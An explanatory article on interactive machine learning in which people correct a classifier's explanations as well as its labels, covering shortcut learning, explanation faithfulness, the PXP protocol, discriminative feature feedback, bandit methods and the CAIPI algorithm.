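# Giving feedback on a classifier's reasons as well as its label

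## Background: the right label for the wrong reason

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label emails as work or personal, or photographs of animals as wolves or huskies. Most classifiers learn from training examples, which are inputs that already have a correct label, usually because a person supplied it. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, until the program's labels agree with those in the examples. Developers usually judge the resulting model by its accuracy, the share of examples held back from training that it labels correctly.

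That procedure doesn't check how the model arrives at a label. The model may have learned the features that define a class, or it may have learned something that merely occurs alongside the class in the available examples. Researchers call such an accidental cue a shortcut, and a model that relies on one to give a correct label is right for the wrong reasons. A person who can only mark labels right or wrong cannot object to the model's reasons. Several lines of research address this by having the system show an explanation beside its label and letting the person judge the two separately.

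### What an explanation looks like

An explanation is whatever the system shows as its reason for the label. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, illustrate the main forms of explanation with a model that approves a loan to a 26-year-old consultant with a salary of 56,000. An attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on that label: +0.6 for the salary, +0.2 for the job, −0.3 for the age. A rule states a condition that also covers other applicants, such as "approve if the salary is above 50,000 and the age above 24". Free text would give the reason in a sentence, for instance that the applicant earns enough to repay.

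For a photograph, the attribution is a map that highlights the influential regions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method for making such maps. LIME cuts the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily and allowing only a few patches a nonzero weight. These weights are the explanation, but because LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals, they may not match the reason, meaning what the model actually relied on.

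### A wolf in the snow

The standard example comes from the same paper, in which Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

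A model might correctly label a photograph of a wolf in a snowy field as "wolf" while the attribution map highlights the snow and not the animal. Without the map, a reviewer would mark the label right and not notice that the model would have given the same answer for a husky in that field, or for the field with no animal in it.

Ribeiro and his co-authors showed ten test photographs to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. The model had labelled eight correctly, but it had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf away from snow "husky". When the students saw only the labels, 10 of the 27 said they trusted the model, and 12 mentioned the background as something it might be using. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The sample is small, and the two mistakes gave the students a clue even before they saw the explanations.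 The picture printed in the paper is one of those mistakes, the husky labelled "wolf". The eight correct labels also relied on the background, but no one checking only the labels would have flagged them.

### Four combinations, and what label feedback does in each

The wolf classifier's label and explanation can each be good or bad. The table shows the four combinations, assuming that the explanation correctly reports the model's reason. This assumption is dropped further down.

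| Label | Explanation | Example | Effect of marking only the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | A wolf, with the muzzle and ears highlighted | Confirms a model that is already on the right track |
| Right | Bad | A wolf, with the snow highlighted | Confirms the shortcut |
| Wrong | Bad | A husky labelled "wolf", with the snow highlighted | Works against the shortcut, without naming it |
| Wrong | Good | A husky labelled "wolf", with the muzzle and ears highlighted | Supplies the correct class; there is no shortcut to remove |

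A small example shows the damage in the second row. Suppose a classifier uses only two features, snow on the ground and a wolf's muzzle. It adds up the weights of the features present and turns the sum *s* into a probability of "wolf" with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If snow has a weight of 2 and the muzzle 0.2, a wolf on snow has a sum of 2.2 and a probability of 0.90. When a person confirms the label, the photograph becomes a training example, and an ordinary training step with a step size of 1 adds the shortfall, 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, to the weight of each feature present. The weight of snow rises to 2.1 and that of the muzzle to 0.3. The model's probability that a husky on snow is a wolf then rises from 0.88 to 0.89, so confirming a correct label has made the next mistake slightly more likely.

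If the husky on snow turns up and the person changes "wolf" to "husky", the same training step takes 0.88 off the weight of snow, almost nine times what the confirmation added. Label feedback can therefore undo a shortcut, provided that the mistakes turn up. In a collection where every wolf stands on snow and no husky does, the classifier labels every image correctly, so the person only ever confirms labels and the accuracy looks excellent.

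Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained a network on a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and it reached 98% accuracy on the training images and 96% on the test images. They then added a small grey square to a corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55%. Although every training label was correct, the network had learned to rely on the square's shade.

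A test set that shares the shortcut will hide the problem. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted items of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added cues that went with the class: a coloured square, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. The more closely the cue tracked the class in training, the better an unguided model scored on test images with the same cue, and the worse it scored once they assigned the cue at random. Ordinary text collections can also contain shortcuts that nobody planted. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. One of the words it relied on was "Posting", part of the message header, which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier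 scored only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects gathered elsewhere. A version trained after someone had removed many such features did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

Some researchers leave out the table's odd case, a wrong label with a good explanation. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, distinguish only three cases because they hold that a wrong prediction must have a wrong explanation. That is true if an explanation is an argument for the label, since a sound argument would have led to the right label. It is less clear for an attribution map, which shows which pixels influenced the label but not how the model used them. A map can highlight the animal's face even when the model labels a husky as a wolf. The person then has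 nothing to object to in the explanation and needs to correct only the label.

### Plausible is not the same as faithful

Explanations often don't show what the model relied on, as the snow map did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, which in practice means that it agrees with what they think should count. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its label. The snow map is faithful but implausible. A map that highlighted the muzzle when the model relied on snow would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst combination when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction about reoffending and takes it for the model's real reasoning.

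Free-text explanations are especially prone to this problem. A separate component trained on human-written explanations learns to imitate them, and nothing ties its text to the computation behind the label. Text that a language model writes before answering is not guaranteed to reflect its reasons either. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, a 2026 paper on emotion recognition, cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which biasing influences changed such text but were never mentioned in it.

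The distinction matters for feedback because a rejected explanation can mean two things. Suppose a person looks at the map of the wolf photograph and replies that snow should not count. The model may have relied on snow, in which case the complaint is deserved. Or it may have relied on the muzzle while the explainer highlighted the wrong place, in which case the person is asking the model to stop doing something it wasn't doing. Teso, Alkan and colleagues warn that such apparent flaws may be artifacts of the explanation, and that asking people to correct them is then deceptive towards the user, uninformative for the machine and a waste of effort.

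An explanation can also leave out a feature that the model relies on, as Ross and colleagues found. They joined two unrelated tables, one of iris flower measurements and one of breast tumour measurements, so that a model could learn its two classes from either. Its average accuracy on test data was 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the four flower columns, so the model was clearly using the flower data. Yet LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data, even when they varied how LIME altered the inputs. They acknowledge that a small table of continuous numbers may be an unusually bad case for LIME. Still, a specialist who would have objected to a cancer model using flower data could not have learned from the explanation that it did.

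Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person can't tell these situations apart by looking harder, because someone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful wouldn't need the explanation. Human judgement measures only how plausible the explanation is. Good results from a system's users don't show that its explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explainer highlights random meaningful words when the label is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust labels that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

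Evidence about faithfulness has to come from experiments on the model. In the most common kind, erasure, researchers grey out the snow, run the model again, and check whether the probability of "wolf" drops sharply. If it does, the map was right about the snow and the rejection should be directed at the model. If it barely changes, the explainer is more likely at fault. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test assumes each part of the input contributes independently, whereas in a large network the parts interact. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simplifies, so they recommend that researchers ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

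### From expert systems to interactive learning

Specialists could dispute a program's reasons long before the classifiers described above existed. In the 1970s Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that helped physicians correct MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics by applying hand-written if-then rules. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a session from December 1975 in which MYCIN has wrongly listed a bacterium among the likely causes of an infection. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led to this conclusion, with the question "Is this rule correct?" The expert answers that it is, but that one of its conditions should have failed. A few more questions reveal that a rule about the organism's family is missing. The expert types it in, and TEIRESIAS reruns the case and gets the right list. The expert could also report that the result was wrong but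 the reasoning had no error, an option Davis kept as a last resort for bugs in the code that applied the rules.

TEIRESIAS differed from later work in two ways. It drew its explanations from a record of the rules MYCIN had actually run, so there was little doubt that they were faithful. Its sessions also started from a wrong conclusion, so they did not address correct answers reached for bad reasons.

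When classifiers began to learn from examples, there were no written rules to inspect, and researchers looked for other ways to collect more than a label. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) had people label documents and also judge which features, in their case words, were relevant to a category. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the passages that supported each label, which they called rationales. In both studies, people told the learner what should count but did not judge explanations that the learner offered.

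Explanatory debugging closed that gap in 2015. Todd Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug, an email sorter that showed which words drove each decision and let users change the words' importance directly. Its classifier was simple enough for the display to show exactly how it calculated each decision. Neural networks are not that simple, and in 2017 Ross and colleagues introduced a training method for them that penalises sensitivity to parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. They reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour.

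Two years later Teso and Kersting combined the pieces into explanatory interactive learning. The learner picks an input and shows its predicted label and an explanation, and the person may correct either before the next round of training. If the label is wrong, the person only has to give the right one. The method asks for a correction to the explanation only when the label is right but the explanation is bad, and the person then lists the parts of the input that should not have mattered.

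## Formal models of the dialogue

In Teso and Kersting's explanatory interactive learning, the learner cannot reply to a correction, and there is no rule for what happens if retraining does not correct the explanation. Formal models specify who may reply, what a reply contains, and when the exchange ends. They also let researchers prove, for example, how many mistakes a learner can make before it gets every label right.

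### The PXP protocol

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes the PXP protocol, which treats a person and a machine as two agents of the same kind. Each can label an input, explain the label and learn from the other. The aim was to test whether each side's explanations make sense to the other. The idea goes back to Donald Michie, an AI researcher who in 1988 sorted learning systems into three grades. Weak systems only improve their own performance. Strong systems must also communicate what they have learned in a form people can understand, and ultra-strong systems must also teach people to perform better. Michie considered only what the machine tells the person, but Baskar and colleagues wanted a test that covered explanations in both directions and that an observer could apply by reading the messages.

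Each agent has a hypothesis, which is its current way of labelling inputs, and a record of the labels and explanations it has received. It also has five functions:

- PREDICT returns the agent's label for an input.
- EXPLAIN returns the agent's explanation for that label.
- LEARN takes the hypothesis and the record and returns a hypothesis, which may be a new one.
- MATCH is true if two labels match.
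- AGREE is true if two explanations agree.

Each session concerns a single input. One agent opens it with a message tagged INIT, containing its label and explanation. The agents then take turns replying with their current label and explanation, and each reply is tagged RATIFY, REVISE, REFUTE or REJECT. Either agent can end the session with TERM.

The agent that receives a message chooses a tag by working out its own label and explanation and comparing them with the sender's.

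| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels match** | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| **Labels differ** | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

In the two mixed cells, the agent runs LEARN, then recomputes its label and explanation before replying. It sends REVISE if both now agree with the sender's and REFUTE if either still differs, so an agent that has changed its hypothesis may still send REFUTE.

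An agent that sends RATIFY or REJECT does not change its hypothesis. That makes sense for RATIFY but is odd for REJECT, because neither agent learns from total disagreement during the session. Suppose the machine labels a husky "wolf" and highlights the snow, and the person replies with REJECT, "husky" and the animal's face. The machine finds that both parts differ and must also send REJECT, and this repeats until one of them sends TERM. An agent runs LEARN when it receives TERM, so the machine can still use the person's answer, but no message shows what it learned.

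### Tracing a right label with a bad explanation

The case that label feedback cannot handle falls in the top right cell. Take the photograph of a wolf in a snowy field:

1. The machine sends INIT with the label "wolf" and a map that highlights the snow.
2. The person would also say "wolf", but because of the muzzle and ears. MATCH is true and AGREE is false. The person runs LEARN, which here means considering whether snow might be a good reason after all, and isn't persuaded. The reply is REFUTE, with "wolf" and the muzzle and ears.
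3. The machine makes the same comparison and gets the same result. It runs LEARN on a record that now includes the person's message. If its new hypothesis gives "wolf" with the muzzle and ears highlighted, it sends REVISE. Otherwise it sends REFUTE with whatever it now has.
4. If the machine sent REVISE, the person finds that both parts agree and replies with RATIFY. If it sent REFUTE, the person can refute again or end the session.

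So the person can object to a correct answer, and the machine has to respond. But the tag doesn't show whether the label or the explanation was wrong. A husky labelled "wolf" with its muzzle highlighted falls in the bottom left cell and also gets REFUTE. The machine can tell the two cases apart because the message contains the person's label and explanation, but the protocol's test of intelligibility uses only the tags, so it can't distinguish them.

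### When a session counts as intelligible

A session is one-way intelligible for an agent if the tags that agent sent include at least one RATIFY or REVISE and no REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both agents. Whether the machine's explanations are intelligible to the person therefore depends on the tags the person sent.

A session in which the person sends only REFUTE fails the test. Baskar and colleagues explain this choice using the example of a mathematical proof. If someone refutes the proof and leaves, the tag alone doesn't show whether they found a faulty step or couldn't follow the argument. But this makes the definition stricter than their initial informal principles, one of which states that an explanation is intelligible to a person who refutes it. A radiologist who points out exactly which finding an explanation missed has plainly understood it, but the session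 fails the test if it ends there.

*Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024), a later paper in which one agent uses a language model, adds a stricter grade. A session is strongly intelligible for an agent only if every tag that agent sends is RATIFY or REVISE. The session would not be strongly intelligible for the person who objected to the snow and got the explanation corrected, because the objection is neither of those tags.

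Baskar and colleagues illustrate the basic definitions with five imaginary machines. In each session the machine opens.

| Machine | What happens | Tags after the machine's INIT | Intelligible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | The label agrees by chance and the explanation is gibberish | Person: REFUTE, TERM | Neither |
| Obdurate | As above, but the session goes on and the machine can't or won't revise | Person and machine: REFUTE in turn, until the person sends TERM | Neither |
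| Compliant | The machine adopts the person's label and explanation | Person: REFUTE. Machine: REVISE. Person: RATIFY, TERM | Both |
| Helpful | The person adopts the machine's label and explanation | Person: REVISE. Machine: RATIFY. Person: TERM | Both |
| Incomprehensible | The person can make nothing of the label or the explanation | Person: REJECT, TERM | Neither |

The Lucky Machine is right for the wrong reasons. The protocol handles the short version of this case well, since it gives the machine no credit for the correct label because the person never sends RATIFY or REVISE.

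Baskar and colleagues then continue the session. The machine keeps revising and its labels keep agreeing with the person's, but its explanations remain nonsense. The tags alternate between REFUTE from the person and REVISE from the machine, and they class the session as intelligible for the machine but not for the person.

Baskar and colleagues' own rules don't allow this sequence. The machine may send REVISE only if its new explanation agrees with the person's. The person then compares the same two explanations, and if both agents' AGREE functions give the same result, the person has to send RATIFY. Baskar and colleagues prove this in an appendix for compatible agents, which are two agents whose MATCH and AGREE functions give the same results on everything they exchange in the session. They define intelligibility only for such agents. A machine whose explanations stay nonsense would have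 to send REFUTE every time, which would make it the Obdurate Machine. The longer versions they give for the Compliant and Helpful Machines break the rule in the same way.

The long Lucky session becomes possible if the agents are not compatible. Under the machine's AGREE function, its new explanation may be close enough to the person's even when the person thinks the two are nothing alike. That seems likely whenever explanations are maps or sentences, so the example may be more realistic than the theory around it. But without compatibility, the tags can cycle forever. Baskar and colleagues prove that compatible agents always finish a session in a version they call PXP(*k*), where *k* limits how many times in a row the agents may exchange the same tag.

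### What the protocol takes for granted

Everything above depends on AGREE, which the protocol doesn't supply. Baskar and colleagues show how to build it for agents that reason with logical rules. For these agents, the explanation is the rule that produced the label, and AGREE uses a standard test from logic programming to check whether two rules are equivalent. For explanations in ordinary language, they expect that deciding agreement may require training another model.

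Attribution maps raise the same difficulty. If a map puts 70% of its weight on the wolf and 30% on the snow, it is unclear whether this matches the view of a person who says that only the animal matters. Someone has to choose a cut-off, and that choice determines whether the person's reply is RATIFY or REFUTE.

AGREE also has to return yes or no, so an agent that isn't sure what an explanation means has no way to ask. Baskar and colleagues compare PXP with a model of explanatory conversation that Madumal and colleagues built from transcripts in 2019. They can translate nearly all of its paths into PXP messages but have to leave out the move in which the explainer answers a question with another question. PXP lets the explainer revise, which the conversation model does not.

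The model also includes an oracle that is always right about labels. Agents can consult it, and every agent must keep its hypothesis consistent with what the oracle has told it. Baskar and colleagues prove that if one agent has the oracle's label for an input and the session ends in consensus, both agents end up with that label. The proof also requires MATCH to be transitive, meaning that if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* matches *c*. The oracle sends no explanation, only a symbol that marks the message as its own, so two agents can satisfy the protocol by agreeing on snow as the reason for "wolf" just as fully as by agreeing on the muzzle.

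This matters for the main correctness result, which links the tags to the informal principles. Under those principles, an explanation is intelligible to an agent if the agent ratifies it, refutes it, or performs better because of it. Baskar and colleagues prove that one of these conditions holds whenever a session is one-way intelligible for an agent.

For RATIFY the proof is immediate. For REVISE it needs the extra assumption that if two agents disagreed about a label or an explanation and one then came to agree on both, that agent's performance has improved. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than shows, that revising is good for a machine. If a model looks at the muzzle and a person wrongly tells it to look at the ground, complying counts as an improvement under this assumption. So does a person's change of mind when the Helpful Machine persuades them to accept a bad reason.

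A Compliant Machine may not have changed what it relies on. REVISE requires only that the machine's label and explanation for this one input now agree with the person's. The definition of EXPLAIN doesn't require the explanation to be faithful, except in the logical case, where the explanation is the rule that produced the label. A machine could pass by memorising the correction for one photograph and still using snow for all the others. It could also leave its labelling unchanged and adjust only the part that draws the maps. Either machine would produce the tags REFUTE, REVISE and RATIFY, and the session would be two-way intelligible. To find out whether a machine had dropped the shortcut, the person would need to open sessions about other photographs, such as a wolf on grass, or alter the photograph and see whether the label changes. PXP allows more sessions but doesn't require them, and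 it has no move for altering an input.

### A teacher who names a distinguishing feature

Learning theorists have asked how many mistakes a learner avoids when a person says why a label is wrong. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that explains its label by citing an example it has seen before. In the paper's illustration, a program sorts animals into mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. Shown a seahorse, it answers "mammal" and explains that the seahorse is similar to a horse, which is a mammal. The person, called the teacher, replies that the right class is "fish" and names living in water as a feature that separates the seahorse from the horse.

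The model's main assumption is that the inputs fall into *m* groups, unknown to the learner. Every input in a group has the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, there is a single yes-or-no feature that is true throughout one and false throughout the other. For example, "lives in water" can separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, since dolphins live in water too. Any decision tree with *m* leaves fits this model, with one group for each leaf.

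The learner keeps a list of rules. Each rule consists of features joined by "and" and belongs to an example the learner has already seen. When a new input satisfies a rule, the learner gives that rule's label and cites its example. If the label is wrong, the learner adds the opposite of the teacher's feature to the rule, so that inputs like the new one no longer satisfy it. When an input satisfies no rule, the learner gives a default label, and if that is wrong, it starts a new rule with the teacher's feature.

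The learner is guaranteed to make at most *m*² mistakes, where *m* is the number of groups, in whatever order the inputs arrive. Every mistake adds exactly one feature to the list of rules. The list has at most one rule per group, so it has at most *m* rules. Each rule has at most *m* features, because it starts with one and gains another only when it has matched an input from a wrong group, after which it never matches that group again. The bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which may be infinite. Learning from labels alone has no comparable guarantee, and rules of this "or of ands" form are a well-known example of concepts that are computationally hard to learn that way.

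Dasgupta and colleagues tried the method on a standard table of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features and seven classes. A program acted as the teacher and chose at random among the features that separated a mislabelled animal from the one the learner had compared it to. In the run shown in the paper, the learner made 14 mistakes before it labelled every animal correctly. One early rule labelled any animal that wasn't aquatic a reptile, because "not aquatic" was the feature that had separated a tortoise from a frog. The learner therefore called a ladybird a reptile, like the tortoise, and the teacher's answer, "six legs", narrowed the rule.

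That repair happened because the ladybird's label was wrong. When a label is right, the teacher gives no feedback, whatever example the learner has cited, so a bad rule can survive. In the final list from the same run, the seventh rule labels as an insect anything that isn't aquatic and hasn't matched an earlier rule. A moth has six legs and flies, so it matches none of the first six rules and gets the correct label because it doesn't live in water. The learner would tell the teacher that the moth is an insect like the housefly, since that rule began with a housefly. The teacher would see a correct label and a sensible comparison, but not the rule. Even a teacher who could see the rule would have no turn in which to object to it.

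The theory doesn't require good features, though Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a careful person would probably have chosen better ones than the program did. "Stands on snow" would be an acceptable feature for separating the wolves from the huskies in the photographs that Ribeiro and his co-authors chose for training, because the guarantee covers only labels and the snow rule labels all of those photographs correctly.

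NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published three anonymous reviews that raise other doubts. One reviewer objected that the method seemed to shift all the work of building the model onto the user, while the learner merely collected rules. After the researchers replied, the reviewer still thought the learner too passive but accepted that naming a feature is not much harder than giving a label. Another pointed out that people like a film for many reasons, so a film recommender might need very many groups, and *m*² mistakes would then be too many. The same reviewer asked what happens when people are not perfect.

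### When the teacher makes mistakes

Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allow some inputs to be exceptions, such as penguins and platypuses, which defy simple rules. For these, the teacher may give a label or feature that doesn't fit the groups. Dasgupta and Sabato show that putting each exception in a group of its own can badly weaken the earlier guarantee. With a single group, one exception and *d* features, the number of groups can jump from 1 to *d* + 1, and the bound becomes useless if the number of features is unlimited. Their algorithm changes a rule only after a feature has come up more often than exceptions could account for, and it deletes rules that grow too long.

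Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that deleting rules is enough to handle exceptions. With *m* groups, a sound rule never needs more than *m* − 1 features, so the learner can delete any rule that reaches *m*. If there are at most *k* exceptions, it makes at most *m*(*m* − 1) + *mk* mistakes. For 10 groups and 5 exceptions, that is 140. The 2020 bound is 915 if all five exceptions might involve the same feature. Both figures are worst cases, and a learner would normally make fewer mistakes.

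The robust versions protect the learner from bad feedback after a wrong label, but they keep the rule that the learner gets no feedback after a right one. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) includes this rule in its definition of a teacher, which consists of two functions. The first gives the label of every input. The second takes a new input and a cited example. If their labels differ, it must return a feature that is true of the new input and false of the example. If their labels are the same, it may return nothing.

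Adding a message to these models would not be enough to let the teacher say "right, but not for that reason." The models assume a separating feature only for groups with different labels. Groups with the same label may overlap, and then no feature can be true of all of one and false of all of the other. A theory of this reply would need its own explanation of when a comparison between two examples with the same label, such as two mammals, is bad, and these papers don't include one.

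Bar Oz and colleagues show how much the feature can help when the label is wrong. They define the DFF dimension, which equals the fewest mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee for a given class of teachers. They then construct a problem where this dimension is 1, but a learner that gets only labels cannot guarantee any finite number of mistakes. If the teacher sometimes departs from the rules, however, a finite DFF dimension no longer ensures that the learner can keep its mistakes close to the unavoidable ones. With label-only feedback, a finite value of the corresponding dimension does ensure this.

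### A single score for label and explanation

Behrens, Teso and Mottin (2021), in *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations*, have the person give feedback in every round, whether or not the label is right. They treat the dialogue as a contextual bandit, a standard problem in which a learner is given a situation, picks one of several options, and receives a reward for that option only. Here the situation is the input, such as a patient's data, and each option pairs a label with an explanation. The learner, EXPLEARN, picks a pair, and the person answers with a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how good it is.

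EXPLEARN estimates the reward of every pair from the rewards it has received so far. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and a measure of its own uncertainty. Pairs similar to ones that earned a high reward get a high estimate, and a function known as a kernel defines what counts as similar. In each round the learner picks the pair for which the estimate plus a multiple of the uncertainty is largest:

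μ(*x*, *z*, *y*) + √β · σ(*x*, *z*, *y*)

Here *x* is the input, *z* the explanation, *y* the label, μ the estimate and σ the uncertainty. The multiplier √β grows slowly over time. The second term makes the learner try pairs with high uncertainty, so a physician using such a system would sometimes see a diagnosis or an explanation that wasn't the system's current best guess.

Behrens and colleagues take the guarantee from earlier work by Krause and Ong. It limits regret, the reward lost in a round when the learner doesn't choose the best pair. With high probability, the total regret over *T* rounds is at most of the order of √(*T* · γ · β), ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ depends on the kernel. Because β contains γ, the bound on average regret per round shrinks towards zero only if γ grows more slowly than √*T*.

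The person's rewards must also come from one fixed function plus bounded noise that averages out to zero. The person can have lapses of attention but can't change their mind about what makes a good explanation. The kernel must also be flexible enough to represent the person's reward function. Behrens and colleagues show that an obvious choice, adding separate kernels for inputs, explanations and labels, is not flexible enough because it ranks explanations the same way for every input. If highlighting the left half of one photograph is best, it is best for all of them. Multiplying the kernels avoids the problem.

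Of the models described here, only this one both penalizes the learner for a right label with a wrong explanation and counts that penalty in a proven guarantee. If the person would score "wolf" with the muzzle highlighted higher than "wolf" with the snow highlighted, a learner that keeps highlighting the snow keeps losing reward, and the bound limits how long that can continue.

The feedback is much less informative than in the other two models, though. Behrens and colleagues don't prescribe a formula, but suppose a person gives half a point for the label and half for the explanation. On the wolf photograph, "wolf" with the snow highlighted scores 0.5, and so does "husky" with the muzzle highlighted. The score doesn't show which part was wrong, so the learner has to find out by trying other pairs. If a photograph has 20 patches and an explanation marks each one as relevant or not, there are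 about a million possible explanations for each label. The kernel spares the learner from trying them all, but a person who could say "not the snow" would identify the error in one reply.

The reward also measures only whether the explanation pleases the person. Behrens and colleagues call their models self-explainable because each label comes with an explanation, without a separate tool to produce one afterwards. They ask that if an explanation marks a feature as irrelevant, changing that feature shouldn't change the reward. But a kernel flexible enough to represent any reward function can also represent estimates that violate this condition. The learner estimates rewards by comparing whole inputs, including any snow in a photograph. After enough wolves on snow, it could learn that answering "wolf" and highlighting the muzzle earns the full reward on such photographs, and then give the same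 answer for a husky on snow. The person would give that answer a lower reward, and the guarantee ensures that such losses become rare over the inputs that come up. If no husky on snow ever comes up, the learner earns the full reward in every round while its label still depends on the snow.

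## How a rejected reason is turned into a change in the model

When a person answers "right, but not because of the snow", that complaint must be converted into a form the training algorithm can use. The PXP protocol leaves this conversion to each agent's LEARN function, and the learners in discriminative feature feedback change their rules only after predicting a wrong label. Most practical methods either add training examples that contradict the rejected reason or change the training objective to penalise reliance on the rejected part of an input.

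### Two rules that fit every label

Ross and colleagues built a data set, known as the colors data, in which each image is a grid of 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ from one another. In class 2, neither condition holds. A classifier could check only the corners, only the top row, or some mixture of the two and label every image correctly, so more labels would provide no evidence for one rule over the other.

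When both rules fit the labels, which one a model learns depends on the type of model. A small neural network learned the corner rule every time Ross and his co-authors restarted its training. When Teso and Kersting gave the same problem to a simpler classifier that favours rules with few features, it leaned towards the top-row rule. A person who knows which rule is correct has to tell the model by some means other than a label.

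### The CAIPI algorithm

Teso and Kersting called their method CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because it uses LIME to explain its labels. It extends active learning, in which the learner starts with a small set *L* of labelled examples and a large pool *U* of unlabelled ones and chooses which inputs a person should label. CAIPI runs as follows:

1. FIT trains a model *f* on *L*.
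2. SELECTQUERY picks an input *x* from *U*, typically one whose label the model is least sure of.
3. The model computes a label *ŷ* for *x*, and EXPLAIN computes an explanation *ẑ* of that label.
4. The person sees *x*, *ŷ* and *ẑ*, and returns the correct label *y* and, in one case, a correction *C*.
5. TOCOUNTEREXAMPLES turns *C* into new labelled examples.
6. The algorithm moves *x* from *U* to *L* with its label *y*, adds the counterexamples to *L*, and runs FIT again.
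7. Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget of rounds runs out or the model is good enough.

The person supplies *C* only when the label is right but the explanation is wrong. If the label is wrong, the person gives only the correct label. If both are right, the input is added to *L*.

LIME gives each part *j* of the input a weight *w*ⱼ, most of them zero. The correction is the set

*C* = { *j* : |*w*ⱼ| > 0 and the person believes part *j* is irrelevant }

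A person can reject only what the explanation highlighted. In Ross's experiment, LIME missed the flower measurements that the cancer model relied on, so this kind of correction could not have stopped the model from using them.

TOCOUNTEREXAMPLES makes *c* copies of the input for each part in *C*. Each copy keeps the label, but the algorithm replaces the rejected part with a random value, an alternative value, or the value that part has in another training example of the same class. If *C* contains two snowy patches and *c* is 3, the algorithm makes six copies of the wolf photograph, all labelled "wolf".

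Two details of this recipe could defeat its purpose. If every wolf in the collection stands on snow, taking the ground from another wolf photograph puts snow back. Each copy, as defined, also has only one part altered, so the second snowy patch would remain for the model to use. Teso and Kersting's illustration avoids this problem by filling all the rejected cells of a sudoku with random numbers at once.

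### Why counterexamples move the weights

The argument for counterexamples is clearest for a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM computes a score *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*) + *b* from the features φ(*x*) of an input and labels the input by the sign of the score. With *y* = +1 for one class and −1 for the other, training looks for the smallest weights *w* that satisfy *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ 1 for every example. The examples with *y* · *f*(*x*) = 1 lie on the margin, and they alone determine the weights.

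Suppose that two copies of the same input, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both lie on the margin. They have the same label, so their scores are equal, and subtracting one score from the other gives

*w* · (φ(*x*₁) − φ(*x*₂)) = 0

The copies differ only in the irrelevant feature. If that feature differs by δ, the equation reduces to *w*₂ · δ = 0, where *w*₂ is the feature's weight. Since δ is not zero, *w*₂ must be zero.

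In an example with invented numbers, the first feature describes the face, with +1 for a wolf's and −1 for a husky's, and the second describes the ground, with +3 for snow and −3 for grass. The training set holds one wolf on snow, (1, 3), and one husky on grass, (−1, −3). The smallest weights that score the wolf at +1 and the husky at −1 are 0.1 for the face and 0.3 for the ground. The ground gets more weight because its values are larger. A husky on snow then scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the model labels it a wolf. If we add one counterexample, the same wolf on grass, (1, −3), still labelled "wolf", the weights become 1 for the face and 0 for the ground. The husky on snow then scores −1, and the model correctly labels it a husky.

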